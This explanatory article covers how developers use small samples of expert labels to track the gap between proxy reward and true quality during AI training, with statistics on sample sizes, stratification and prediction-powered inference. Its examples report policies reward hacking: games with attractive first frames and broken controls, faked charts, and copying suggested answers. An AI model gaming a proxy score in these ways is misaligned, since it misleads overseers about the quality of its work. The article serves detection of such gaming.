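# Using small samples of expert human labels to track the gap between proxy and true quality during AI training

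## What a spot check is meant to measure

A spot check in AI training is a small sample of a model's outputs that experts grade by hand, so that the developer can compare their grades with the automatic score the model is trained to raise. Developers use automatic scores because training produces far more outputs than people could read. But the score is only a proxy for what people want, and a model can learn to raise it without doing better work. Regular spot checks are meant to reveal this while the developer can still fix the score.

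### Training against a score

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, and the kind of output it produces changes as training goes on. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes one common procedure. In the run that produced the report's first model, each training step began with 32 questions, and the policy wrote 16 answers to each. A program scored every answer, checking the final result for mathematics problems. For each question, the training procedure subtracted the average of the 16 scores from each score and divided the result by the scores' standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers score 1 and the others score 0, the four get values of about +1.7 and the other twelve get about −0.6. The update makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, with a penalty that keeps the policy near a recent version of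 itself. Each complete answer is a *rollout*, and a saved version of the policy from one point in the run is a *checkpoint*.

Apart from that penalty, the policy is trained only on the score. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. A reader who spent five minutes on each answer and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 220 years to read them all.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, met the same obstacle when training agents on video games and simulated robotics, and called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive". They instead showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A second network learned to predict those preferences, and the agent trained on the predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The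 second network is a *reward model*, and its output is one kind of *proxy score*, the cheap automatic score that training raises. Other proxy scores come from a language model acting as judge, a rubric or a suite of software tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that proxy scores are also used because human preferences are noisy and hard to observe, and because qualities such as truthfulness are hard to define in code.

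A proxy score can diverge from true quality even when the policy learns exactly what the score rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. With an imperfect proxy, the model's score improves on new examples too, but the score doesn't quite measure true quality.

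*CogEvol* (2026), a company's account of training models to build interactive teaching pages, describes a reward based on screenshots of the pages. The policy learned to produce games with an attractive opening frame and broken controls. When the team gave games a third of the training batch, the games got worse by 12.1 points. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, earning a high proxy score without doing the intended task. *Overoptimization* is the broader term for training past the point where a higher proxy score still brings higher quality. In many experiments, true quality rises for a while before it falls.

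Some developers limit their use of risky proxy scores. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because those models proved easy to hack in long runs, and in a later stage of 1,700 steps it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400. A fixed limit like that requires no expert labels during the run, but developers get no warning if 400 steps are too many.

### The proxy–gold gap

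A *gold label* is a judgment that the developer trusts more than the proxy score, here usually a new one made by an expert. The terms "proxy" and "gold" follow *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an experimental study that used a fixed reward model in place of human raters because human preference data was too expensive for careful measurement. Such a stand-in is called *simulated gold*.

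For checkpoint *t*, write $\bar P_t$ for the average proxy score of its outputs and $\bar H_t$ for the average gold label that experts would give to the same outputs. The *proxy–gold gap* is

$$G_t = \bar P_t - \bar H_t .$$

A positive gap means the proxy overstates the policy's quality. (Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" for single outputs as true reward minus proxy, which has the opposite sign.) *Drift* between an earlier checkpoint *s* and a later checkpoint *t* is the change in the gap, $G_t - G_s$.

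Suppose a policy answers the same broad set of medical questions at each of 20 checkpoints in a training run. At each checkpoint, a judge model scores 100,000 answers by estimating the probability that an expert would accept each one. Experts read 200 of those answers and mark each 1 for acceptable or 0 for unacceptable, which gives 4,000 labels for 2 million answers over the run. If the proxy average at checkpoint 5 is 0.70 and experts accept 130 of 200 answers, or 0.65, the estimated gap is 0.05. If the proxy average at checkpoint 10 is 0.80 and experts accept 132 of 200, or 0.66, the estimated gap is 0.14, so the drift since checkpoint 5 is 0.09.

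A policy can do poor work and still have a gap near zero. If a judge gives a policy a score of 0.30 and experts would also accept 30% of its answers, the gap is zero. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) makes the same point about a related quantity, the difference between a model's failures on all the requirements its designers care about and its failures on the requirements used in training. A small difference certifies good behavior only if the model also has few failures in training. Any record of a run should therefore include the gold average alongside the gap.

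### Putting both scores on one scale

In the example, the subtraction makes sense because the judge and the experts answer the same question. Raw scores often have no common unit. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues turned the difference between two clips' total rewards into a probability of preference, so adding the same constant to every clip's total would change no prediction. Because the level of the score was arbitrary, they shifted it to an average of zero. This does no harm in training, but a developer who repeated the shift at every checkpoint would record a proxy average of zero each time and lose the rise that a spot check is meant to test. Ratings from separate fits have the same problem. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The opposite directions are informative,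 but subtracting 803 from 1808 does not give a meaningful gap because the two ratings share no unit.

Rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1 is not enough to make them comparable either. *CogEvol* did this for 128 pages and found an average reward of 0.54 against an average human rating of 0.25. It attributes the difference to the rater using the low end of the scale more. Such an offset would cancel out of a drift estimate if the raters kept the same habits from one checkpoint to the next, so drift can be easier to trust than the size of the gap.

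A stricter design gives both graders identical instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had the training judge and a panel of three stronger models score the same responses against the same rubric, so any gap had to come from the judging. The paper used the panel only for evaluation and treated it as a stronger reference, not as the truth. This design misses faults in the rubric itself, because if the rubric omits something that matters, neither score accounts for it and the gap stays at zero.

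Changing the proxy also changes the scale. Whenever *CogEvol* revised its reward, it rescored every earlier model under the new version. One model's drop on games measured 9.7 points with the screenshot judge but 36 points with a reward based on operating the controls.

### Three questions that need different samples

Estimating the average gap at one checkpoint calls for a simple random sample of its outputs. With 200 labels, the example's gap of 0.14 has a margin of error of about ±0.07 at the 95% confidence level.

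It is harder to tell whether the gap has grown since an earlier checkpoint, because the comparison carries the sampling error of both samples. The drift of 0.09 has a margin of error of roughly 0.09, so it could still be due to chance. The two samples must also use the same mix of prompts, the same instructions and equally strict raters, so that only the policy differs. *CogEvol* reports that testers found 6 of 24 pages unusable before the reward was repaired and 3 of 30 afterwards, but the prompts differed between the rounds, and the paper calls the comparison directional.

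A rare serious failure is hard to detect with either of these samples. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, which makes 100 dangerous answers at each checkpoint. A random sample of 200 will contain none of them 82% of the time. Even if the judge gives all of them full marks and the experts give them zero, they add only 0.001 to the average gap. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the same problem in self-driving cars, where a model can imitate human drivers better on average, because of routine stretches of road, while it handles rare hazards worse. They propose a separate test distribution for hazards, however rarely hazards occur in ordinary driving. For a spot check, this means a targeted sample, drawn from the places where a failure is most likely. Such a sample over-represents failures by design, so its plain average can't be used to estimate the average gap.

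### Whether repairs can keep up with the policy

The value of early warning depends on whether strong optimization of any imperfect proxy ends in divergence, which is disputed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of the claim that it does. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. For example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being but put only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The general theorem requires, roughly, that raising any attribute far enough loses more utility from the others than it adds, and that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough. Optimizing any fixed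 proxy then eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off, whatever the optimization method. Lambert likewise calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in training on human feedback, because the reward is itself a learned model.

The theorem applies to a fixed proxy optimized indefinitely, and it does not predict when the downturn will come. The other side replies that developers keep revising the proxy. The rule-based part of the slide reward in *CogEvol* went through five versions, each of which closed a loophole the policy had just found, such as faking charts out of styled text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates the repair. A separate language model searches rollouts for emerging hacks and describes each as a behavior to penalize, and the new penalties apply from the next batch. This is very fast, but it catches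 only what the separate model recognizes as a hack.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when repair succeeds. They let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, and assume that the system never wastes resources, so that it gives up one attribute only to gain on another. Around the current state there is then a neighborhood in which a higher score, under a well-chosen proxy, does mean a better outcome. The person can count on improvement as long as the system cannot leave that neighborhood before the next update. Speed of change multiplied by the time between updates has to stay below a limit. (Without the no-waste assumption, the only safe move in the worst case is to switch the system off at once.)

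The person in this model observes the state of the world exactly, but a developer with 200 labels per checkpoint can only estimate it, and the sampling error lengthens the real interval between updates. If drift takes three checkpoints to distinguish from noise and the repair takes one more, the policy has had four checkpoints to change.

Delay also matters in Paul Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment*, which defends continual retraining. When the inputs change, a system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new data corrects it. The total loss after *T* decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, should grow only in proportion to $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, where *ρ* is the most loss a single decision can cause and *k* is the delay before new data takes effect. This is expected but not proven for neural networks. The argument fails if a few decisions can do irreversible harm,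 and then searching for rare failures matters more than measuring the average gap. It also assumes a perfect objective to retrain on, which in practice would have to come from gold labels.

Human labels can fail to measure true quality. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment: Why the Gap Always Wins*, Gaikwad (2025) studies human feedback that is systematically biased on a fraction of cases that the learner cannot identify. Gaikwad constructs two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only on those cases. Labels from all other cases cannot distinguish the two worlds, so a learner with a limited number of queries may settle on the wrong one. If something flags the biased cases, the learner can concentrate its queries there and reduce the expected loss to a chosen level. Experts who misjudge one kind of answer will also misjudge it in a spot check, and a larger random sample will not correct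 the error.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, describe a race between selection, which eventually favors whatever a fixed detector misses, and developers, who keep building better detectors. Their paper is about drift in a model's aims, not in a score, but the structure is the same. They guess that the worry will prove either mistaken or manageable. The outcome depends mainly on which side moves faster, and theory alone does not settle that.

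### Labels that measure and labels that train

Once experts have graded 200 answers, the developer can use the labels in two ways. *Measuring labels* serve only to estimate the gap between proxy and true quality. *Training labels* are used during the run to refit the reward model or correct the judge.

Feeding expert labels back into training can greatly improve results. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with a small language model on arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, which was right about 30% of the time. Training on the proxy alone taught the model to copy the suggestion in 99.7% of cases, and accuracy fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318. Mixing verified labels into the reward without correcting the proxy barely helped when 5% of answers were verified, and accuracy ended at only 0.448 when 20% were. Using 1,288 verified labels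 to correct the proxy, plus 4,096 to set up the reward model, brought accuracy to 0.981. Verifying every answer took 25,600 labels and reached 0.982. Arithmetic has exact answers, so this is a favorable case for any method that relies on trusted labels.

Labels used to train the proxy can't also be used to check it, because fitting a reward model means adjusting it until it agrees with its training labels, including their accidents and rating errors. In the extreme case, a reward model that memorized all 200 verdicts would show no gap on those answers, however large its gap on the other 99,800. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the comparisons for each of their predictors and tuned the fitting to keep the loss on these between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. Even a carefully fitted reward model therefore did noticeably better on labels it had already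 seen. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua fix the model before drawing fresh examples, so their guarantee holds however the model was trained.

Labels can stop being independent even if they are never used for training. *CogEvol* used the same measure of agreement with human ratings to choose among candidate judge prompts and to report how well the judge agreed with people, which tends to overstate agreement for the chosen prompt. A developer who picks the best of 20 checkpoints by its 200 labels has the same problem, and needs new labels to estimate that checkpoint's true quality.

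The order in which the developer uses the labels also matters. The developer can use the labels from checkpoint 7 to measure the gap there, and then to help correct the judge. But to measure drift at checkpoint 8 under the corrected judge, the developer has to score the checkpoint 7 answers again and compare the new scores only with expert labels that weren't used in the correction. If 150 of the 200 labels were used to correct the judge, 50 are left for this comparison.

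## How many labels are needed, and which outputs to draw

### Averages and changes

Suppose experts accept a share $\bar s$ of *n* randomly drawn outputs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of that share, roughly its typical distance from the true pass rate, as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n},$$

and the 95% confidence interval as $\bar s \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. With 200 labels and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points and the margin is about ±7 points. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of *n*, halving it takes 800 labels, and a margin of one point takes about 9,600.

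The number of labels needed hardly depends on how many outputs there are to sample from. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, notes that precision depends largely on the number of units sampled, not on the fraction of the population sampled. A developer whose next run produces ten times as many outputs therefore needs about as many labels as before for the same margin of error.

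The simple formula is unreliable when nearly all outputs pass or nearly all fail. If experts find one failure in 200, it gives an interval for the failure rate that extends below zero. The Wilson interval runs from about 0.1% to 2.8%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for this method and others.

Comparing two checkpoints takes many more labels. With *n* labels at each, and pass rates near 50%, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. An observed change counts as significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true change *δ* must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. (The 80% is the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a change that is really there.) Solving for *n* with a change of 5 points gives

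$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.5}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

labels at each checkpoint. With only 200 at each, the test would detect a 5-point change 17% of the time, and only a change of 14 points would give 80% power. A true drift of 9 points, the size of the one in the medical example, would register slightly less than half the time.

Even a test with thousands of questions can leave small differences between models unsettled. Chandrahas reanalyzed the published scores of nine models on an exam of 14,042 questions. After a correction for the 36 possible comparisons between models, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking could have been due to chance. Each of those three gaps was between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Only total scores were public, and question-by-question results might have separated more of the models.

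A developer needs fewer labels if both checkpoints get the same prompts. A sample that happens to include many hard prompts then lowers both pass rates, so the effect partly cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Miller gives a sample-size formula that allows for this. If the chance of passing varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, and has a correlation of 0.5 between the two checkpoints, the formula gives about 1,310 labels per checkpoint instead of 1,570. With a perfect correlation it gives about 1,050, and the remaining noise comes from the policy answering the same prompt well on one try and badly on the next.

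If a developer uses the same prompts at every checkpoint, it may end up tuning the policy to them. As a compromise, it could keep half the prompts from the previous checkpoint and draw the rest afresh. The US Current Population Survey, which measures unemployment, similarly replaces only part of its sample of households each month, to limit the burden on them.

### Several outputs from one prompt

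All these figures assume that the labels are independent, but answers to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model testing:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m-1).$$

Here *m* is the number of outputs per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts on outputs from the same prompt. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels they are worth. If, as before, the chance of passing varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, *ρ* is one third. Two hundred outputs from 20 prompts, ten from each, have a design effect of 4. Their labels are worth 50 independent labels, so the margin of error is ±14 points instead of the ±7 that 200 independent labels would give.

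The loss can be larger in practice. On a reading-comprehension test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error about three times the naive one, so each label carried about a ninth as much information as an independent label. Twenty prompts may also be too few to estimate the standard error. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters (here, prompts), below which the usual correction tends to understate the standard error.

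Training logs usually contain several answers to each prompt. One step of DeepSeek's run covered only 32 questions, so under the same assumption about difficulty, labeling 200 answers from that step would give about as much information as 70 independent labels. Expert time costs far more than generating another answer, so a spot check of the average should normally use one output per prompt.

### Failures that occur once in a thousand

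If a share *p* of outputs fail, the chance that *n* random outputs include at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 1 in 1,000 outputs fails, a random sample of 200 labeled outputs has an 18% chance of including at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% requires $0.999^n = 0.05$, or about 3,000 labels. For any small failure rate *p*, the number needed is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

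If experts find no failures in *n* labels, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). For 200 labels the limit is 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 dangerous answers in a pool of 100,000. At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/*n*, or 2.3% for 200 labels.

Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 40 of the 200 medical answers concern drug doses and experts find no failures among them, the true failure rate on doses could still be as high as about 7%.

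Pooling labels across checkpoints helps less than it seems to, because a failure can start late in the run. Finding no failures in 20 checkpoints of 200 labels each would put the average failure rate over the run below 0.075%. But if a failure first appeared at checkpoint 18 and affected 1 in 1,000 outputs, experts would have had only a 45% chance of seeing it in the 600 outputs they labeled from then on.

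Finding one failure is also much easier than measuring how often it occurs. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000 random labels. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power takes about 23,500 labels at each checkpoint.

### Dividing labels between flagged and unflagged outputs

Experts can find rare failures sooner if a program that takes little compute first flags likely ones. In a pool of 100,000 outputs with 100 failures, a program that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good outputs would flag 90 failures and 999 good outputs. The other 98,911 outputs would contain the 10 failures it missed. About 8% of flagged outputs would be failures, compared with about 0.01% of unflagged ones.

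The two groups are *strata*, subgroups that the developer samples separately. If stratum *h* makes up a share $W_h$ of the pool and experts find a failure rate $\bar y_h$ in its sample, the estimate for the whole pool is $\sum_h W_h \bar y_h$. Its variance, the square of the standard error, is

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h},$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts in the stratum and $n_h$ is the number of labels spent there. One more label in stratum *h* reduces the variance by about $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h^2$. The best split makes this saving equal everywhere, so the labels should be proportional to $W_h\sigma_h$. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation* after Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, although Tchuprow had derived it in 1923.

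In the example, $W_h\sigma_h$ is 0.0109 × 0.275 = 0.0030 for flagged outputs and 0.989 × 0.01005 = 0.0099 for unflagged ones. So 23% of the labels go to flagged outputs and 77% to unflagged ones. The table compares ways to use 1,000 labels, treating the pool as very large.

| Method | Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Standard error (points) | Efficiency against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 11 | about 989 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
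| In proportion to stratum size | 11 | 989 | 0.096 | 1.1 |
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 0.046 | 4.6 |
| Neyman allocation | 232 | 768 | 0.041 | 6.0 |

A random sample would need about 6,000 labels to match the last row. Proportional sampling barely helps here because it allocates only 11 labels to the stratum with most of the failures.

If the flagger is expensive to run, the developer doesn't have to run it on every output. Deming's *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959) describes a two-stage plan that classifies only a large preliminary sample, then subsamples each stratum to reach the Neyman proportions.

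The estimate remains valid despite the lopsided sample because each label counts in inverse proportion to its output's chance of selection. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of 1952. For a pool of *N* outputs, where output *i* has a known chance $\pi_i$ of entering the sample,

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

In the example, each sampled flagged output stands for 4.7 outputs and each sampled unflagged one stands for 129. The sixfold gain is therefore an average over very uneven results. About 92% of the time, the 768 unflagged labels contain no failure and the estimate is near 0.09%. The rest of the time, even one missed failure adds 0.13 points and raises the estimate above 0.2%. A developer who sees such a jump at one checkpoint should draw more unflagged outputs before concluding that the policy has got worse.

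### If nobody checks the unflagged outputs

Spending every label on flagged outputs does little harm as long as the flagger really catches 90% of failures. The estimate is then 0.09% instead of 0.10%, with a smaller sampling error than any method in the table.

Training can change the catch rate, though. Suppose the policy drifts toward a kind of failure that the flagger does not recognize, so the true failure rate rises tenfold to 1% while flagged failures stay at 90. Experts who see only flagged outputs will still report a failure rate of 0.09%. Under Neyman allocation, the 768 unflagged labels would include about seven failures on average, and the chance of finding none is below 0.1%. Even with a budget of 200, the 154 unflagged labels would include at least one failure about three times in four. These 154 are also a nearly random sample of the pool, so they can estimate average quality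 to within about 8 points, compared with 7 if all 200 were random.

Some methods instead correct the flag rate for the flagger's known mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a relationship that can be rearranged as

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

With the true values, this gives a failure rate of (1.089 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 0.1%. But if the developer puts the false-alarm rate at 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate falls to 0.04%. The catch rate is even harder to estimate, because it requires known failures, and 200 random outputs contain 0.2 of them on average. Feng and colleagues found that having to estimate these rates made results clearly worse even in an easier test, which used 100 human labels and a failure threshold of 25%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad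 Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise by restricting both rates to plausible ranges. A version with separate ranges for each band of judge confidence cut mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, but a range that excludes the true rate biases the result.

### When the scores guide the sample

For an average, the proxy score itself can define the strata. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on collections of outputs that people had already labeled in full, so they knew the right answer. They sorted the outputs into ten score bands and sampled each in proportion to its size. On three sets of human preferences, this cut mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling without score bands. For most of 19 question-answering systems, it cut the error by more than half. The final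 estimate used only the human verdicts. (Using the scores as predictions as well is a separate source of savings.)

Allocating labels among score bands according to the judge's confidence was riskier. It reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% in the worst case. In that case, the judge rated the top-scoring answers as good with near certainty, so the rule cut their labels from 25 to 5, although people accepted only 77% of those answers. Overoptimization is likely to produce the same pattern of high, confident scores on outputs that experts would reject. Sampling each score band in proportion to its size is therefore a safer way to track the average gap, but the search for rare failures needs a separate allocation of labels.

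The benefit also depends on the material. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used exam questions and found that sampling each stratum in proportion to its size reduced error by 9% compared with random sampling. Allocating the sample according to a smaller model's uncertainty reduced error by 16% compared with random sampling, which was close to the best possible for those strata.

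A developer could instead estimate each stratum's variation from a small pilot sample. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noise in a small pilot can make Neyman allocation worse than an even split. In the flagger example, a pilot of 100 unflagged outputs would almost certainly contain no failures, and the formula would then assign that stratum no labels. *TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the allocation as each label arrives, but still recommends a minimum quota in every stratum. It warns that delayed or batched labels can distort the early allocations, and expert grades usually arrive in batches.

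### What a search for failures can establish

Instead of sampling at random, experts or automated attackers can rewrite prompts until the policy fails. One confirmed failure proves that the policy can fail in that way, which even 3,000 random labels might not reveal. But 30 failures in 100 attempts can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows how likely the search was to reach each output. A search that finds no failures doesn't bound that rate either, because the attackers may only have tried the wrong things. Two hundred random labels with no failures would give an upper confidence bound of 1.5%.

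Hand-picking "typical" outputs has a similar weakness. Neyman wrote partly in response to two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, who had to choose which census records to keep before the originals were destroyed. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts to match the national averages on selected characteristics. Neyman showed that stratified random sampling was better than this kind of selection as it was then practiced. Random selection gives a known margin of error without assuming that the sample resembles the population in ways nobody has checked.

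A search can yield a rate if the developer records the chance of drawing each output and weights the results accordingly. For language models this is often possible, because the model assigns a probability to every word it writes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more readily. They sample *k* answers from the altered model *q* and weight each by how likely the original model *p* was to write it:

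$$\hat p_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the altered model is 50 times as likely to write counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples per prompt.

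Sampling from an altered model works only if that model can produce every kind of failure that the original can. If it almost never produces some kinds, the sample will usually miss them and the estimate will usually be too low. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such samplers reproduce a model's real rare outputs. For reference, they drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model and used simple text patterns to find behaviors such as profanity. No method reproduced the rare outputs faithfully with little compute. Rewriting the instructions or altering activations brought little improvement beyond about 100,000 model calls, and fine-tuning on real examples caught up only after about a million. How well altering activations worked depended more on the behavior than on how rare it was. A developer should therefore check such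 an estimate against brute-force sampling on a few behaviors before relying on it for others.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that a developer can only extrapolate to them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem formally for small models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took it to larger ones by estimating, for each prompt, the probability $p_i$ that a single answer shows the unwanted behavior. The chance of seeing it at least once across *n* prompts is then

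$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which reduces to the earlier formula when every prompt carries the same risk. Usually a few prompts carry most of it. The method takes the ten riskiest prompts in a test set, fits a straight line to their probabilities on a suitably transformed scale, and extends the line to estimate the worst prompt in a much larger set.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst-prompt risk 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, but not to detect a doubling in risk between checkpoints. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Each forecast applies to one fixed model, so the developer has to estimate the probabilities again after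 further training.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate between models instead. They blend a model's word-by-word predictions with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, measure how often the blends comply, and extend the trend in a straight line to the original model. Among prompts that had produced no harmful answer in 100 tries, this method predicted which would produce one in 100,000 tries. Ordinary sampling needed up to 30 times as many rollouts to predict this equally well. The result is about telling risky prompts from safe ones, which is easier than estimating how often each prompt produces a harmful answer. Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight-line trend in one small model, and the method needs a second model in which the failure is common.

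All these methods rely on an automatic check, such as a judge model or a keyword, to decide which outputs count as failures. They can make a known failure much less work to measure, and the flagged outputs are good candidates for expert review. But if the policy has learned to produce bad answers that the check accepts, the forecast will be too low however many outputs the developer generates. Only expert labels on outputs that passed the check can reveal this error.

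## Combining a few human labels with many proxy scores

At each checkpoint in the medical example, a judge scores all 100,000 answers and experts label 200 of them. So far the scores have only helped choose which answers the experts read, but they can also make the estimate more precise. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the average gold label from all the proxy scores and uses the expert labels to correct the scores' error.

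The correction is essential. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems using only a language model judge's scores. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. They were narrow because scores were plentiful, but they centered on the wrong value. Prediction-powered intervals, which combine the same judge's scores with human ratings, contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human ratings alone.

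### The estimator step by step

Let $P_i$ be the proxy score of output *i* and $H_i$ its gold label. Suppose *N* outputs have scores and experts have labeled *n* random ones. The estimate of the average gold label is

$$\hat H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j}_{\text{average score of all outputs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labeled}} (H_i - P_i)}_{\text{correction from the labels}} .$$

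At checkpoint 10 of the example, the judge's average over all the answers is 0.80, and experts accept 66% of the 200 they read. If the judge's average on those 200 answers is 0.82, the correction is 0.66 − 0.82 = −0.16, and the estimated pass rate is 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64.

The correction, with its sign reversed, estimates the proxy–gold gap, here 0.16. The simpler estimate used so far was 0.14 because it compared the average score of all the answers with the experts' verdicts on the sample, while the new one compares scores and verdicts on the same answers. The judge scored the sampled answers 0.02 higher than the pool, so they were probably slightly better than average, and the raw 66% is probably a little too high.

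The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the labeled outputs are a random sample of the pool and, as in any spot check, the judge wasn't trained on their labels. If the judge scores every answer 0.1 too high, the first average rises by 0.1 and the correction falls by 0.1, so the estimate stays the same.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that survey statisticians know this method as the difference estimator. They have long used it when they know something about every household but can interview only a few.

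### How much weight to give the scores

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat H) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{H-P}^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\sigma_{H-P}$ that of the differences between label and score. (The formula treats the scored pool and the labeled sample as separate, which makes no practical difference with 200 labels in 100,000.) The first term is negligible in a pool this large. Labels alone would give a variance of $\sigma_H^2/n$, so the scores help only if the differences vary less than the labels themselves.

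A poor judge can make them vary more. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.33, against 0.47 for the experts' verdicts. Expanding the variance of the difference gives

$$\sigma_{H-P}^2 = \sigma_H^2 + \sigma_P^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_P ,$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between gold label and proxy score. At a correlation of 0.7 this is 51% of $\sigma_H^2$. At 0.3 it is 107%, so the developer would do better to ignore the scores.

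A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the scores a weight *λ*:

$$\hat H_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labeled}} H_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labeled}} P_i\right).$$

The bracket measures how much the labeled sample's average score differs from the pool's, and *λ* sets how far to adjust for it. With *λ* = 0 the estimate uses the labels alone, and with *λ* = 1 it is the original PPI estimate. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*. The weight that minimizes the variance is

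$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H,P)}{(1+n/N)\,\sigma_P^2}.$$

When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is the slope of the line that best predicts the gold label from the proxy score. In the example, it is 1.0 at a correlation of 0.7 and 0.43 at a correlation of 0.3. Because the developer knows the pool's average proxy score almost exactly, subtracting $\hat H_\lambda$ from that average estimates the gap with nearly the same margin of error as $\hat H_\lambda$ itself.

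### How many labels the scores replace

With the best weight and a large pool, the variance is about

$$\frac{\sigma_H^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}.$$

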